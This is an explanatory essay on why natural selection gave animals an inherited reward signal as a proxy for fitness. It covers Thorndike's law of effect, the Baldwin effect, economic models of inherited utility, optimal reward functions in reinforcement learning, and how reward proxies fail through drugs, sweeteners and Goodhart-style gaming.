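# Why the brain has a reward signal: learning, the Baldwin effect and evolution's proxy for fitness

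## Fitness, learning and reward: the basic ideas

The brain's reward system marks some events as good and others as bad, and it makes an animal more likely to repeat whatever led to the good ones. For most mammals, sweet food, warmth and sex are good, while pain and cold are bad, and young animals do not have to learn these preferences. Natural selection, however, works only through the spread of genes. Since the 1890s, psychologists and biologists have studied why it produced animals that pursue sweetness and warmth, and how well that pursuit helps spread their genes. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up these questions later, because many of the machines they build also learn from a reward signal.

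### Fitness, and what an animal inherits

Natural selection happens when animals of one species differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those inherited differences affect how many offspring an animal leaves. Variants that lead to more offspring become more common. *Fitness* is how well an organism's genes spread to later generations compared with those of others, so survival counts only as far as it helps the genes spread. A bird could not notice a 10 per cent advantage from its own few broods, but an advantage of that size is enough to spread a variant through a population. Suppose one bird in a thousand carries a variant that leaves 10 per cent more descendants per generation than the alternative and, for simplicity, that all its offspring inherit it. After a hundred generations, about 93 per cent of the population will carry the variant.

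Some behaviour comes from the genes. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike, in *Animal Intelligence* (1898), defined instinct as "any reaction which an animal makes to a situation without experience", which also works as a definition of inborn behaviour. Such behaviour can still vary with the situation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), gives the example of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which alternates between swimming in a straight line and tumbling on the spot. When it senses that glucose is increasing, it swims for longer and tumbles less, so on the whole it drifts towards food. But if every trail of glucose ended in phenol, a poison, the bacterium would keep following the trails, because its behaviour depends on what it senses now and not on past outcomes. In learned behaviour, by contrast, experience changes how the animal responds when the same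 situation returns.

Learning is one form of *plasticity*, the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits or behaviour in different conditions. Bone is also plastic, as the English psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1896) showed in *On Modification and Variation* with an example from the zoologist August Weismann. When a broken bone heals crooked, the fine plates inside it rearrange themselves along the new lines of pressure. Offspring inherit tissue that responds to pressure in this way, but not the new arrangement. Morgan called a change that an individual acquires in its lifetime a "modification" and a difference that starts in the egg or sperm a "variation", and his argument about evolution depends on this distinction.

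Calling a response "inborn" means only that it appears without practice in the conditions usual for the species, not that it is purely inherited. *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900*, by the historian Gregory Radick, describes work on water fleas whose spines grew shorter as their water grew dirtier. Their offspring, born into clean water, grew full-length spines. The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon concluded that such a spine is neither purely inherited nor purely acquired, and the same is true of behaviour.

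### A chick and two caterpillars

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. Morgan's chicks are a simple example. Morgan's *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894) relates that he hatched them in an incubator so that no parent could teach them anything. They pecked from the start. In one experiment that Radick describes, a chick pecked at both sorts of caterpillar in a mixture, one tasty and one nasty. The next time, it ate the tasty sort and shrank from the other. Morgan found that chicks very quickly learned to link the look of the cinnabar moth's caterpillar with its taste.

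The *situation* is what the chick senses at a given moment, such as a striped caterpillar within reach. Its *actions* are to peck or to walk past. A *policy* is the rule that determines which action the chick takes in each situation, and the newly hatched chick's policy is roughly to peck at anything small. The *reward function* is the rule that gives each event a score, positive for good and negative for bad. Suppose a tasty caterpillar scores +1 and a nasty one −1 (the numbers are invented). An event that counts as good without any learning, such as the pleasant taste here, is a *primary reward*. *Value* is the chick's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. Before its first meal, both kinds of caterpillar have a value of about zero. When the chick bites a striped one, it gets −1 instead of the zero it predicted. Its estimate for striped caterpillars falls, and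 its policy changes so that it no longer pecks when it sees stripes.

Value differs from reward most plainly when the reward comes late. In the standard theory the value of a situation is the expected sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the one after, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Say that a tasty caterpillar sits under a leaf. Turning the leaf over brings no reward, and eating what lies beneath brings 1 a step later. With γ at 0.9 the leaf has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, or 0.45 if only half the leaves hide anything. A chick that went by immediate reward alone would never turn a leaf.

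Writers on the subject often conflate the reward function, the values and the dopamine signal, which causes much confusion. The core of the reward function has to be inherited, and *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) gives the reason. If learning shapes behaviour, something must evaluate the results, and if the animal learned that evaluator too, something else must have guided that learning. To end this regress, at least one evaluator must be unlearned. Values, however, depend on what each animal has experienced. Two chicks with the same tastes will value striped caterpillars differently if only one of them has bitten one. Russell mentions money as something people learn to want because it eventually leads to reward, so it has value but is not a primary reward.

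Dopamine is a chemical that brain cells release and that takes part in learning. Russell describes the reward system as a signalling system that works through dopamine, with sweet foods raising the level and hunger and pain lowering it. This is fine as a first sketch, but it can give the impression that dopamine is itself the reward or the pleasure. Many neuroscientists instead interpret brief bursts of dopamine as a *reward prediction error*, which is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted before. On this interpretation, when a chick bites into a caterpillar exactly as tasty as it expected, it gets the full reward and still values such caterpillars highly, but the bite produces hardly any dopamine signal.

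### Russell's argument

According to Russell, it is nearly impossible for an animal to work out which of its actions will do most to spread its genes in the long run. Evolution has therefore supplied what he calls "built-in signposts": good food, the absence of pain, and sexual activity. Animals that are better at following them tend to leave more descendants. The signposts are a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly.

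Russell then argues that learning speeds up evolution as well as helping the learner. If the genes specify only part of a good way of behaving and each animal learns the rest during its life, selection has far less to find. He illustrates this with a six-digit code of which evolution sets three digits. This argument is his version of the *Baldwin effect*, in which learning during life changes which genes are selected, although nothing learned is written into the genes. He adds the condition that the animals survive while they are still learning.

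The usual account also assumes that learning and evolution favour the same behaviour, which is true only if the inner signal that guides learning tracks fitness. Russell argues that the signal must be "at least somewhat aligned" with fitness because selection shaped it: animals whose learning drove them away from mates and towards predators would not survive long. But the signal is only a crude guide, and he lists ways of collecting reward that probably do the genes no good, such as taking drugs, drinking large amounts of sugary drinks and playing video games for eighteen hours a day. He thinks a person who could electrically stimulate their own reward system would probably keep doing so until they died. He even suggests that a species of sloth on an island off Panama may be dying out because it pursues reward at the expense of fitness. When pursuing a proxy stops serving the goal it stood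 for, this is called *proxy failure*. Drugs are an example of *hijacking*, a kind of proxy failure in which something triggers the reward signal without the fitness benefit that the signal evolved to track.

Some steps of this argument are stronger than others. It is hard to dispute that a thoroughly perverse reward signal would die out along with the animals that had it. But this doesn't show how closely the surviving signals follow fitness, and it holds only in surroundings like those in which the signal evolved. Russell grants this limit when he says that learning to maximise reward in natural environments will usually help. His claim that we have the Baldwin effect to thank for the spread of neurons through the animal kingdom goes further than the argument supports. As he says himself, an animal that can learn copes with a wider range of circumstances, and that advantage to the individual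 might explain the spread of learning even if learning did not speed up evolution.

### Where the ideas come from

Thorndike supplied the account of learning. In 1897 and 1898 he shut hungry cats in wooden boxes, with food in sight outside, and timed how long each took to find the action that opened the door, such as clawing at a loop of wire. At first a cat would squeeze, bite and claw at everything. One cat took 160 seconds on its first trial in the simplest box, then 30, then 90, and only 7 by the twenty-fourth. The uneven times are evidence against sudden understanding, because a cat that had understood the loop should have been fast from then on. Thorndike wrote that the successful impulse was "stamped in by the resulting pleasure" while the others faded.

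In another box he opened the door whenever the cat happened to lick or scratch itself. The cats learned to do this too, although licking does nothing to open a door. An animal that learns this way will come to repeat any act that good results happen to follow, so what it learns depends heavily on what it counts as good.

Thorndike later named this principle the *law of effect*. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) states that responses accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to recur in it, while discomfort weakens the connection. The delay must be short. If the door took five hundred seconds to open after the cat turned the button, Thorndike expected that the cat would almost certainly never form the habit. An action's effect on how many grandchildren an animal has takes far longer than that to appear, so an animal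 that learns by the law of effect cannot be learning from its fitness directly.

In 1896, two years before the puzzle-box monograph, Morgan and the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin both presented the idea that learning can influence evolution at a meeting in New York, according to Radick. The palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn published the same idea independently a few months later. All three were trying to resolve a dispute about inheritance. Followers of Lamarck held that offspring inherit what their parents acquire through use and practice. Weismann had argued that the evidence for this was wholly insufficient, but habits and instincts do often look as if one had turned into the other.

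Morgan proposed a sequence that makes acquired traits appear to be inherited when they are not. When conditions change too fast for new variations to keep up, individuals plastic enough to adjust survive and the rest die. Their offspring don't inherit the adjustment, so each generation has to make it again. But selection, which used to remove any marked departure from the old form, no longer removes variations that happen to lie in the same direction as the adjustment. An animal born with such a variation gets further with the same effort, and over many generations the trait becomes inborn. In Morgan's words, "Modification would lead; variation follow in its wake." Biologists now call this result *genetic assimilation*.

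Baldwin (1896), in *A New Factor in Evolution*, called the process "organic selection". The name "Baldwin effect" dates from a 1953 essay by the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson. A reviewer, in *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin*, thought it important that traits can appear first as individual adaptations, but objected that if the capacity to adapt is itself inborn, chance variation and natural selection still fully explain how the traits evolve. That seems right, but it hardly weakens the proposal, since Baldwin meant organic selection to supplement natural selection.

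Baldwin's claim was also weaker than Russell's idea of a shortcut. He imagined a species whose members learn to grasp with the thumb opposite the fingers. Because they all learn it, natural selection does not favour an instinct for it, which "might be waited for indefinitely by the species". Learning here keeps the animals alive and sets a direction for genetic change, but it appears to slow that change down.

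Baldwin asked how a creature picks out, from everything it might do, the acts that are good for it. He answered that organisms repeat movements that renew conditions which are "pleasure-giving and beneficial". Although he knew that learning could go wrong, remarking that a creature that imitates injurious acts helps natural selection to kill it off, he treated pleasure and benefit as the same thing. Batali and Grundy point out that pleasure is not a feature of the physical world and that animals had to evolve a tendency to feel it in conditions that help them reproduce, a considerable achievement that Baldwin's proposal leaves unexplained. By 1911, Thorndike had written that what satisfies an animal often favours the life of its species, but that the two are not the same. He gave overeating and drunkenness as examples of things that satisfy people but harm them, and added that many useful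 conditions do not satisfy at all.

Distinguishing what is pleasant from what is beneficial raises three questions to test. Why is there an inner signal at all, when selection could in principle have fixed the right response to each situation, as it has for *E. coli*? Does learning speed up evolution, as Russell holds, or does it protect poor genes from selection, as Baldwin's thumbs suggest it might? How and in which surroundings does the signal go wrong, how often does this happen, and how much does it reduce fitness?

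## Theory: why natural selection would build an inner measure of good and bad

Batali and Grundy use a regress argument to claim that an animal that learns must inherit at least one way to evaluate results. A rat may learn to like a smell because it comes before a full stomach, but the chain of learned likings has to end in something the rat likes without having learned to.

This argument applies only to animals that learn, and it leaves open what the evaluator should measure. Since selection favors fitness, one might expect animals to inherit a desire for fitness, or at least for surviving offspring, and to work out how to achieve it.

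### Why fitness cannot be the signal

Nothing in an animal's body detects fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter between people leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time, and note that the chance varies with the partner's age and health. People can't perceive that chance, but they can perceive a face or a smell, and genes can change how much they like it. In an example from Rayo and Robson (2012), *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the match between two parents' immune systems affects their children's fitness. No one is born knowing this, but partners with compatible immune systems appear to smell good.

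The effects of an act on fitness also come too late for an animal to learn from them by Thorndike's law of effect. Offspring arrive weeks or years after the meals and escapes that made them possible, and after thousands of other acts that might equally be responsible.

Offspring are also few. In a population of constant size, each couple leaves two on average, so an animal that judged its choices by its own offspring would have very little evidence. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, work out an example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has these probabilities reversed. An animal that doesn't know this tries each option once, then sticks with whichever gave more offspring, or picks at random if they gave the same number. A produces more offspring with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the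 two tie with probability 4/9, so the animal ends up with A in 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 of cases and with the worse option, B, in the remaining third.

An animal born with a preference for A never makes this mistake. It has 5/3 offspring on average, against 14/9 for the animal that chooses by experiment, an advantage of about 7 per cent per generation. Over a hundred generations, that would give it roughly a thousand times as many descendants. The experimenter would need about twelve trials of each option to bring its risk of error below one in twenty. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes the inherited preference as replacing one individual's experience with that of many.

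An individual cannot learn some lessons at all. An animal that dies from eating a poisonous berry can't learn to avoid it. If some of its relatives are born disliking the berry's bitter taste, they survive and the dislike spreads. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people are likely to be especially afraid of dangers they cannot safely test for themselves.

### Two plants

Selection can fix a behaviour directly, such as a preference for option A, only if that behaviour stays the right one for long enough. Suppose two plants grow wherever a species lives. In half the places only the first is nourishing, and in the other half only the second. An animal with an inborn preference for the first plant gets 100 good meals out of 100 in half the places and none in the others, which averages 50. Another animal has no inborn preference between the plants but feels nourishment as good. It samples each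 plant five times, gets five good meals out of those ten, and eats the better plant for the remaining ninety. It gets 95 good meals wherever it is born.

If the first plant were nourishing in more than 95 per cent of places, the inborn preference would do better than learning, so learning is worthwhile only when places differ enough. It also helps only if the animal judges its meals by the right measure. An animal that felt the useless plant as good would use the same ability to learn to choose that plant, and would end up with 5 good meals. One that cared only about offspring would have learned nothing after ten meals, because no offspring would have arrived, and it could do no better than guess.

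Here the animal inherits a response to something that is good for it everywhere. The plant that provides it varies from place to place, so each animal has to find out which one it is.

### What genes can carry and what individuals find out

Economists have modelled this division of labour, with an inherited utility function doing the job of the reward function. *Utility* is the score that a chooser gives to each outcome. The framework comes from the theory of the firm, in which an owner who cannot watch a manager all day sets the manager's pay, and the manager, who knows the business from day to day, decides what to do. Robson and Robalino put natural selection in the owner's place and the individual in the manager's. Robson and Samuelson (2011) explain in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* that when they describe evolution this way, they mean that individuals with the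 most successful utility function would come to dominate the population, not that evolution literally solves a problem.

In Robson and Robalino's foraging model, an animal divides its time among several foods and looks for each one in one of several locations. The mix of foods it obtains determines how fast it produces offspring. Selection could fix the animal's whole timetable if the chance of finding each food in each location had stayed the same for long enough. When these chances change too quickly for that, the animal has to discover them itself. But the effect of each mix on offspring is the same as it was for the animal's ancestors, and the animal could hardly discover the benefits of a balanced diet on its own. It therefore does best if it inherits a liking for each mix that matches this effect and then pursues what it likes.

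In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) considered an animal that chooses repeatedly between two gambles with unknown odds, each yielding varying amounts of food. The animal first alternates between them, keeping a running total of how much more utility one has given than the other. Once the difference passes a set threshold, it chooses the leader from then on. This rule requires no beliefs about probabilities. Robson proved that if the animal's utility for an amount of food equals the rate at which that amount produces offspring, the rule gives the highest expected number of offspring, provided the animal makes a large number of choices.

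An inner measure that only added up food could lead an animal to have fewer offspring. Suppose an animal produces offspring at a rate equal to the square root of the food it eats per day. One option always gives 4 units of food, and another gives 0 or 10 with equal chances, an average of 5. An animal that counted food would choose the second option, but it would then produce offspring at an average rate of only about 1.6, compared with 2 for the first. The tenth unit of food therefore has to feel less valuable to the animal than the first.

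Robson also proved a converse, that an animal whose rule gives the best result for every possible pair of gambles must choose as though it used this utility function, whatever goes on inside the animal. This premise is very demanding, since no real animal has to cope with every possible gamble.

Robson's other argument for utilities is that they reduce the number of instructions an animal must inherit. Among N foods there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so an animal that inherited the right choice for every pair would need 45 instructions for 10 foods and 4,950 for 100. With utilities, it needs one score per food and a way to compare scores. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, sees no reason why inborn choices should work pair by pair. His doubt is reasonable, but the obvious alternative, an inborn ranking of foods, is already a crude utility function.

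### Why animals like food and not only offspring

In principle, an animal could inherit all this knowledge as beliefs instead of likings. If it wanted only offspring and knew exactly how food leads to them, it would eat in order to have them. Rayo and Robson accept that this would work. They consider an action whose effect on fitness depends on the state of the world. Some of the relevant information has stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the fact that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The individual can observe other information, such as where the prey is today. An individual that knew both would need no utility except fitness itself. At the other extreme, if utility could depend on every detail the individual observes, the individual could be an automaton that gets a reward of 1 for the right act in each situation and 0 for anything else. Rayo and Robson find both cases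 unrealistic. Nobody is born knowing about nutrition, and an animal that draws its own conclusions is probably more efficient than one with an immense list of instructions.

That leaves an individual that knows t but not s, and whose utility can reflect s but not t. Under certain assumptions about the signals and the actions, Rayo and Robson prove that the best result comes from a utility function of the form

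U = y + α(x, s)

Here the individual values fitness and also values the act itself, by an amount α that depends on the inherited information.

In slides on the same model, Rayo and Robson apply this to effort, and simple numbers show how it works. Say that each unit of effort has an unknown return σ and that x units of effort cost x²/2, so that y = σx − x²/2. The best amount of effort then equals the expected return. The experience of past generations points to a return of 10, the individual's own impression points to 4, and both deserve equal weight, so the best estimate is 7. An individual that wanted only offspring would go by its own impression and stop at 4. Now give it an inherited liking for effort worth 10x − x²/2. It maximises

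(4x − x²/2) + (10x − x²/2) = 14x − x²

and chooses 7. If its own impression had been 8, the same liking would have led it to 9, which is again the right answer. If the inherited information deserved nine times the weight of the individual's own, the liking would have to be nine times as strong.

By its own estimate, this individual gives up some expected offspring for the sake of the effort. It actually has more offspring on average, because its estimate leaves out information from its ancestors' experience. Although the formula contains y, the animal needs no idea of fitness. Fitness depends on the act and the circumstances, and Rayo and Robson point out that one can write the same utility function in terms of those alone.

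According to Samuelson and Swinkels, a liking is easier to inherit than a belief because mutations can easily make an animal like carrots a little more or less, and selection will favour whichever animals do best, however complicated the reason. Building a brain that knows about vitamin A and its effects on health would take vastly more trial and error.

Samuelson and Swinkels also ask how strong a liking should be. In their model, an individual accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat, and then succeeds or fails, where success might mean living long enough to reproduce. The individual forms an estimate, δ, of how much eating raises its chance of success. Success gives it a utility of 1 and eating gives it a utility of k, so it eats whenever k + δ is above zero. Since the estimate may be wrong, they prove that the best k makes the individual undecided exactly when eating would,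 on average, make no difference to its chance of success. If an estimate of zero is right on average, the best k is zero, however valuable the food.

In one example, an individual can see exactly how likely it is to succeed if it eats, a chance that varies evenly between 0 and 1. If it doesn't eat, its chance is always one third, but its impression of that chance is uninformative and also varies evenly between 0 and 1. The best strength of liking for eating is one third. The individual succeeds about 52.5 per cent of the time with this liking, compared with half the time with none. With perfect information, it would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time.

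How strongly an individual likes something depends on how badly they misjudge its benefit in close cases, because in other cases a small change in liking would not alter the choice. The strength of a liking is therefore a poor guide to how much good the thing does. Where the individual's judgement is almost worthless, the urge has to be very strong. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which nobody can put off for more than a few seconds.

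The same person may also judge well in one setting and badly in another. A hunter may know a lot about the dangers of today's hunt but little about the risk of famine next year. A strong liking for meat would send him on hunts that are too dangerous, while a weak one would let him leave available meat uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels show that a moderate liking for meat, combined with discomfort at leaving it uneaten in plain sight, can do better than either. This might be why cashews on the table are harder to resist than cashews in the pantry. If so, this temptation would have been useful in itself and wouldn't need explaining as a relic of scarcer times. The model shows that this combination could be useful, but not that people's information really differs in this way.

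Robson and Samuelson add that a signal made of brain chemistry can only be so strong, and that individuals make mistakes when two options feel nearly the same. Feelings should therefore change steeply over the range of outcomes an animal is likely to face, and that range should move as the animal's circumstances change. In their model, an individual that foresaw these shifts would make worse choices early on, so the best design leaves it with mistaken expectations about how it will feel. They connect this with a finding from psychology that people expect to be much happier if they move to California, mostly because of the weather, even though Californians are no happier than anyone else.

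### The best reward for a limited learner

Computer scientists have reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define an *optimal reward function*. They start with a particular learner, a range of environments that it may meet, each with its probability, and a measure F that gives a fitness score to a whole life history, h. Equip the learner with a candidate reward function r, let it live and learn in environments from that range, and average the fitness of the resulting lives. The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average:

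r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where E stands for the expected value. The learner itself never uses F. It learns to get as much r as it can.

One candidate reward is fitness itself, for example one point for each birth and nothing for anything else. Because fitness is among the candidates, the optimal reward can never do worse than fitness and may do better. This is true by definition, so it isn't evidence about animals. It remains to explain how a different reward could do strictly better than fitness when fitness is also the measure of success.

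Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that rewarding more than the final goal can help when the learner has limits. Imagine a bird that looks for a worm in three dead-end corridors and can plan only three steps ahead. If eating is its only reward, then whenever the worm is further away than that, every move looks equally worthless and the bird wanders at random. If it also gets some reward for doing what it hasn't done lately, it searches one corridor after another until a worm comes within range. In one of their simulations, where the bird could not see worms from a distance, it ate one about every 13 steps with this extra reward and almost none when eating was its only reward.

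In the planning task, the advantage disappeared for a bird that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere. It also disappeared for a bird that could not plan at all, because such a bird ignores its reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits never needs a reward different from the true goal. Robson makes a similar point about the chess program Deep Blue, which could look only a limited number of moves ahead and had to score the positions it reached by the pieces left on the board. A player who cannot see the end of the game does better by valuing queens, even though capturing one isn't the same as winning. A liking for nourishment helps an animal in much the same way, because no animal can plan from today's meal to its grandchildren.

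The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as on the surroundings. Two species that live in the same place but differ in memory or foresight might need quite different rewards. In these models, the best values are systematically inaccurate. They overrate effort, food in plain sight or novelty by roughly the amount that makes up for what the animal doesn't know or can't work out. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes an organism's inherited values as its internal representation of the demands of fitness, which is mostly fine as a summary but makes the values sound accurate.

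### Has anyone explained where reward comes from?

Vromen accuses Robson of assuming what he sets out to explain, because Robson gives his individuals a utility function from the start and then shows that it serves them well. In Vromen's view this explains, if anything, why our ancestors evolved the intelligence to act on their likings, not why they had likings. He also thinks that keeping a running total over a long series of trials would have overtaxed their memory. They might more plausibly have repeated an option if the last try felt good enough and otherwise switched, but an individual that followed this rule could switch back and forth forever. Robson also offers no evidence that our ancestors faced gambles like these, or that they ever competed with rivals whose every choice was inborn.

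The first objection is fair as a point about history, since Robson proves which utility function would win but not how the first one arose. The objection about memory is weaker. Robson reports an experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some immediate reward to gather information and came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. They may not have followed Robson's rule, but a small brain can evidently get close to the best result.

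Vromen suggests that evolution gave people a collection of specialised mechanisms, rather than making them automata or all-purpose choosers. He takes this idea from evolutionary psychologists, whose examples include mechanisms for finding food, choosing mates and detecting cheats. Each mechanism switches on in its own circumstances and makes some things much easier to learn than others. Together they can produce flexible behaviour, and they save time and computation on recurring problems.

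If this is right, it counts against a single utility function that ranks everything, but hardly against inherited evaluators. The regress argument applies to each mechanism that learns, so each needs some inborn standard. Batali and Grundy already describe the motivation system of real animals as spread across the nervous system, the senses and the chemistry of the body. Vromen accepts that Robson's conclusions may turn out to be right, but he is pretty sure that the arguments for them will not.

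Hamidi and Deacon (2025) make a more radical criticism in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. The "dogmas" are three habits of thought that Abel and colleagues criticised in 2024: researchers model the environment in detail but have no agreed account of the agent, they treat learning as a search for a solution rather than as continual adaptation, and they suppose that a single reward signal can express any goal. Hamidi and Deacon add that the theory doesn't explain where rewards come from. Standard reinforcement learning takes reward as given. Other theories derive reward from the body's set points, such as its normal temperature, and then credit evolution with the set points. Hamidi and Deacon argue that crediting evolution, as Singh and colleagues also do, leaves the explanation incomplete, because evolution requires organisms that already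 maintain and reproduce themselves. They conclude that a full explanation has to begin with the physics of how such organisms are possible.

This regress differs from the one that Batali and Grundy described, in which learning could not begin if the chain of evaluators never ended. Hamidi and Deacon describe a chain of explanations, and one explanation can be sound even if the next is missing. Selection can explain why, among organisms that reproduce, those that feel nourishment as good come to outnumber those that don't, whether or not anyone has explained the origin of life. Hamidi and Deacon also say that they have not shown how their account would work in a brain.

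Singh and colleagues define optimal reward without committing to any particular evolutionary process, and in one experiment they searched for it by having a computer try 54,000 candidates. Natural selection has to reach it through mutations, each of which must do well enough in the animals that carry it. This is plausible for a liking that already exists, since selection can adjust it in small steps, as with the carrots, but none of these models explains how an animal first came to like anything.

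## Theory: how a proxy for fitness fails

Even the best reward functions in these models are inaccurate, so an animal that learns will also repeat acts that are rewarded only because the signal is wrong. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that every imperfect proxy carries this risk once rewards or selection depend on it.

Their first example comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid residents one cent for every rat's tail. Soon rats without tails were running through the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty. When the payments ended, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged. Economists call this *Goodhart's law*: a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

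### From rat tails to habits

John and colleagues describe all such cases in the same terms. A *regulator* (the colonial government) pursues a *goal* (fewer rats) by rewarding or selecting *agents* (the residents) according to a proxy (tails). Neither the regulator nor the agents have to be conscious. They take the brain's regulator to be the system that sets priorities among possible behaviours, and its agents to be patterns of activity that stand for particular foods, plans and habits. These patterns compete for attention, time and energy, and bursts of dopamine strengthen the patterns that preceded them. A habit has no intentions, but it will grow stronger if it sets off more dopamine than its rivals, whether or not it helps the animal.

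In this account, the proxy for fitness is the dopamine signal, whereas in the models of Robson and others it is the reward function. The two views are compatible because learned values are a proxy based on inherited rewards, which are themselves a proxy for fitness, and either proxy can fail.

According to John and colleagues, a regulator needs a proxy because it can't observe its goal directly, can't foresee every consequence of an act, and must rank its options on a single scale in order to choose. The limit on foresight matters most for what follows, because there are endless possible environments that an animal's ancestors never encountered.

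### Why pursuing a proxy makes it worse

Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and some ways of raising it serve the goal better than others. Suppose that eating ripe fruit raises both an animal's reward and its fitness, that watching for predators raises only its fitness, and that licking a sweet but useless resin raises only its reward. Learning strengthens the habits of eating fruit and licking resin, and licking resin takes some time away from watching for predators. Reward, which was a fair guide to fitness, becomes a worse one once the animal learns about the resin. John and colleagues add that acts which raise only the proxy are often easier than acts which also serve the goal, as breeding rats was presumably easier than hunting them in sewers.

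A mild form of the problem affects any noisy measure. Suppose a food's taste equals its nourishment plus an unrelated error, and that nourishment and error follow bell curves of the same width. A food that tastes 2 points better than average will then, on average, be only 1 point more nourishing. The tastiest food is still the best choice, but it will usually be less nourishing than its taste suggests.

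The outcome is much worse if the proxy is badly wrong at the very top of its scale. Suppose one food in a hundred is a decoy, which tastes better than anything else but has no nutritional value. The taste of every other food exactly matches its nourishment, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An animal samples n foods at random and from then on eats only the tastiest. The chance that its sample includes a decoy is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

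| Foods sampled | Chance of meeting a decoy | Average nourishment of the food chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 300 | 95% | 0.05 |

Searching more helps an animal until it has sampled about ten foods, because it finds better real food. Beyond that, more searching does harm, and an animal that samples 300 foods ends up far worse off than one that eats the first thing it finds. The animals differ only in how thoroughly they search, since they all have the same sense of taste and the same decoys around them.

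The result depends on how tasty the decoy is. If it tasted only average, an animal that sampled ten foods would settle on it about once in 5,000 cases, because it would nearly always find something tastier. Searching therefore protects an animal from errors in its reward signal for average-tasting foods, but exposes it to errors for the tastiest ones.

John and colleagues stress that the pressure does not always lead to failure, by which they mean any divergence between proxy and goal, not only a complete breakdown. Some proxies are hard to raise without serving the goal, because the two share a cause. Others inflate but stay informative, as when everyone's marks rise but the best students still get the highest marks. A regulator may also accept some noise if a better measure would take too many resources. And if regulators are themselves under selection, those with the worst proxies disappear.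 A company that rewards its sales staff for the wrong thing may go bankrupt, and an animal with a badly misleading reward signal will leave few offspring.

### Three routes to reward without fitness

A proxy for fitness can fail when a drug or an electrode triggers the reward signal directly, without any food, warmth or mate. John and colleagues describe how drugs that raise dopamine strengthen the habit of taking them. The brain also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the user needs larger doses and other activities come to seem less worthwhile. Selection could not have prepared the brain for every chemical that has this effect.

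Reward can also mislead when a cue loses its link to fitness in new surroundings. Sweetness used to be a fairly reliable sign of sugar, but the sweetener aspartame binds to the same receptor as sugar and tastes about 200 times as sweet. The tongue and brain work as they always did, but intensely sweet food can now contain hardly any energy.

John and colleagues hesitate to call this example a failure, because people choose sweeteners to avoid calories. Whether a proxy has failed depends on the goal. Contraception is a clearer case. It counts as proxy failure if the goal is fitness, because it reduces people's number of offspring, but it often makes their lives better and is hardly a failure by that standard.

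The last way a proxy can fail is that another organism produces the cue for its own benefit. Many female fish and birds prefer redder males, and biologists often take the red pigments, called carotenoids, as a sign of good condition. But some male fish make other red pigments that may take fewer resources to make, and some male birds have feather structures that make the colour look stronger without extra pigment. The females can't always tell the difference. In an odder example, newborn opossums have to race to their mother's teats, and one observer counted 18 competing for 13. Speed is a rough sign of health, but an infant that has put its growth into strong forearms can beat a healthier rival.

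These routes can overlap. A manufacturer that designs a snack around people's taste for sugar and fat changes their surroundings and also profits from the cue. The distinction is still useful because an organism that profits from the cue may respond to any repair, whereas a chemical that happens to fit a receptor will not.

It also matters whether pursuing the proxy caused the failure. In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, their reply to commentaries on the article, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) call a failure *closed* if pursuing the proxy made it worse and *open* if the cause lay elsewhere. If a plant with sweet, useless berries spreads into a valley by chance, sweetness becomes a worse guide, but the failure is open because the animals didn't cause it. If the plant's berries become sweeter because animals prefer sweet ones, the failure is closed because the animals' preference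 is driving it. They point out that relying more on the proxy may still help when the failure is open, but tends to make a closed failure worse.

### Learning is faster than selection

An animal that tries one new food a day has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the decoy within 300 days. Selection can correct the signal only if some animals are born with a variant that makes the decoy less attractive, and that variant then spreads. With a 10 per cent advantage, a rare variant takes about a hundred generations to spread, as in the earlier example of the birds. If the decoy halves an animal's number of offspring, the variant takes only about 14 generations, or roughly 350 years in people.

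Severe flaws should therefore disappear much sooner than mild ones. The flaws that remain will mostly be recent, mild or rarely triggered, or will do their harm after the animal has finished breeding. Drugs and sweeteners are very recent on an evolutionary timescale. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024), the psychiatrist George Ainslie says he thinks selection is probably already correcting the brain's response to drugs, and cites a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations. But any such correction takes generations.

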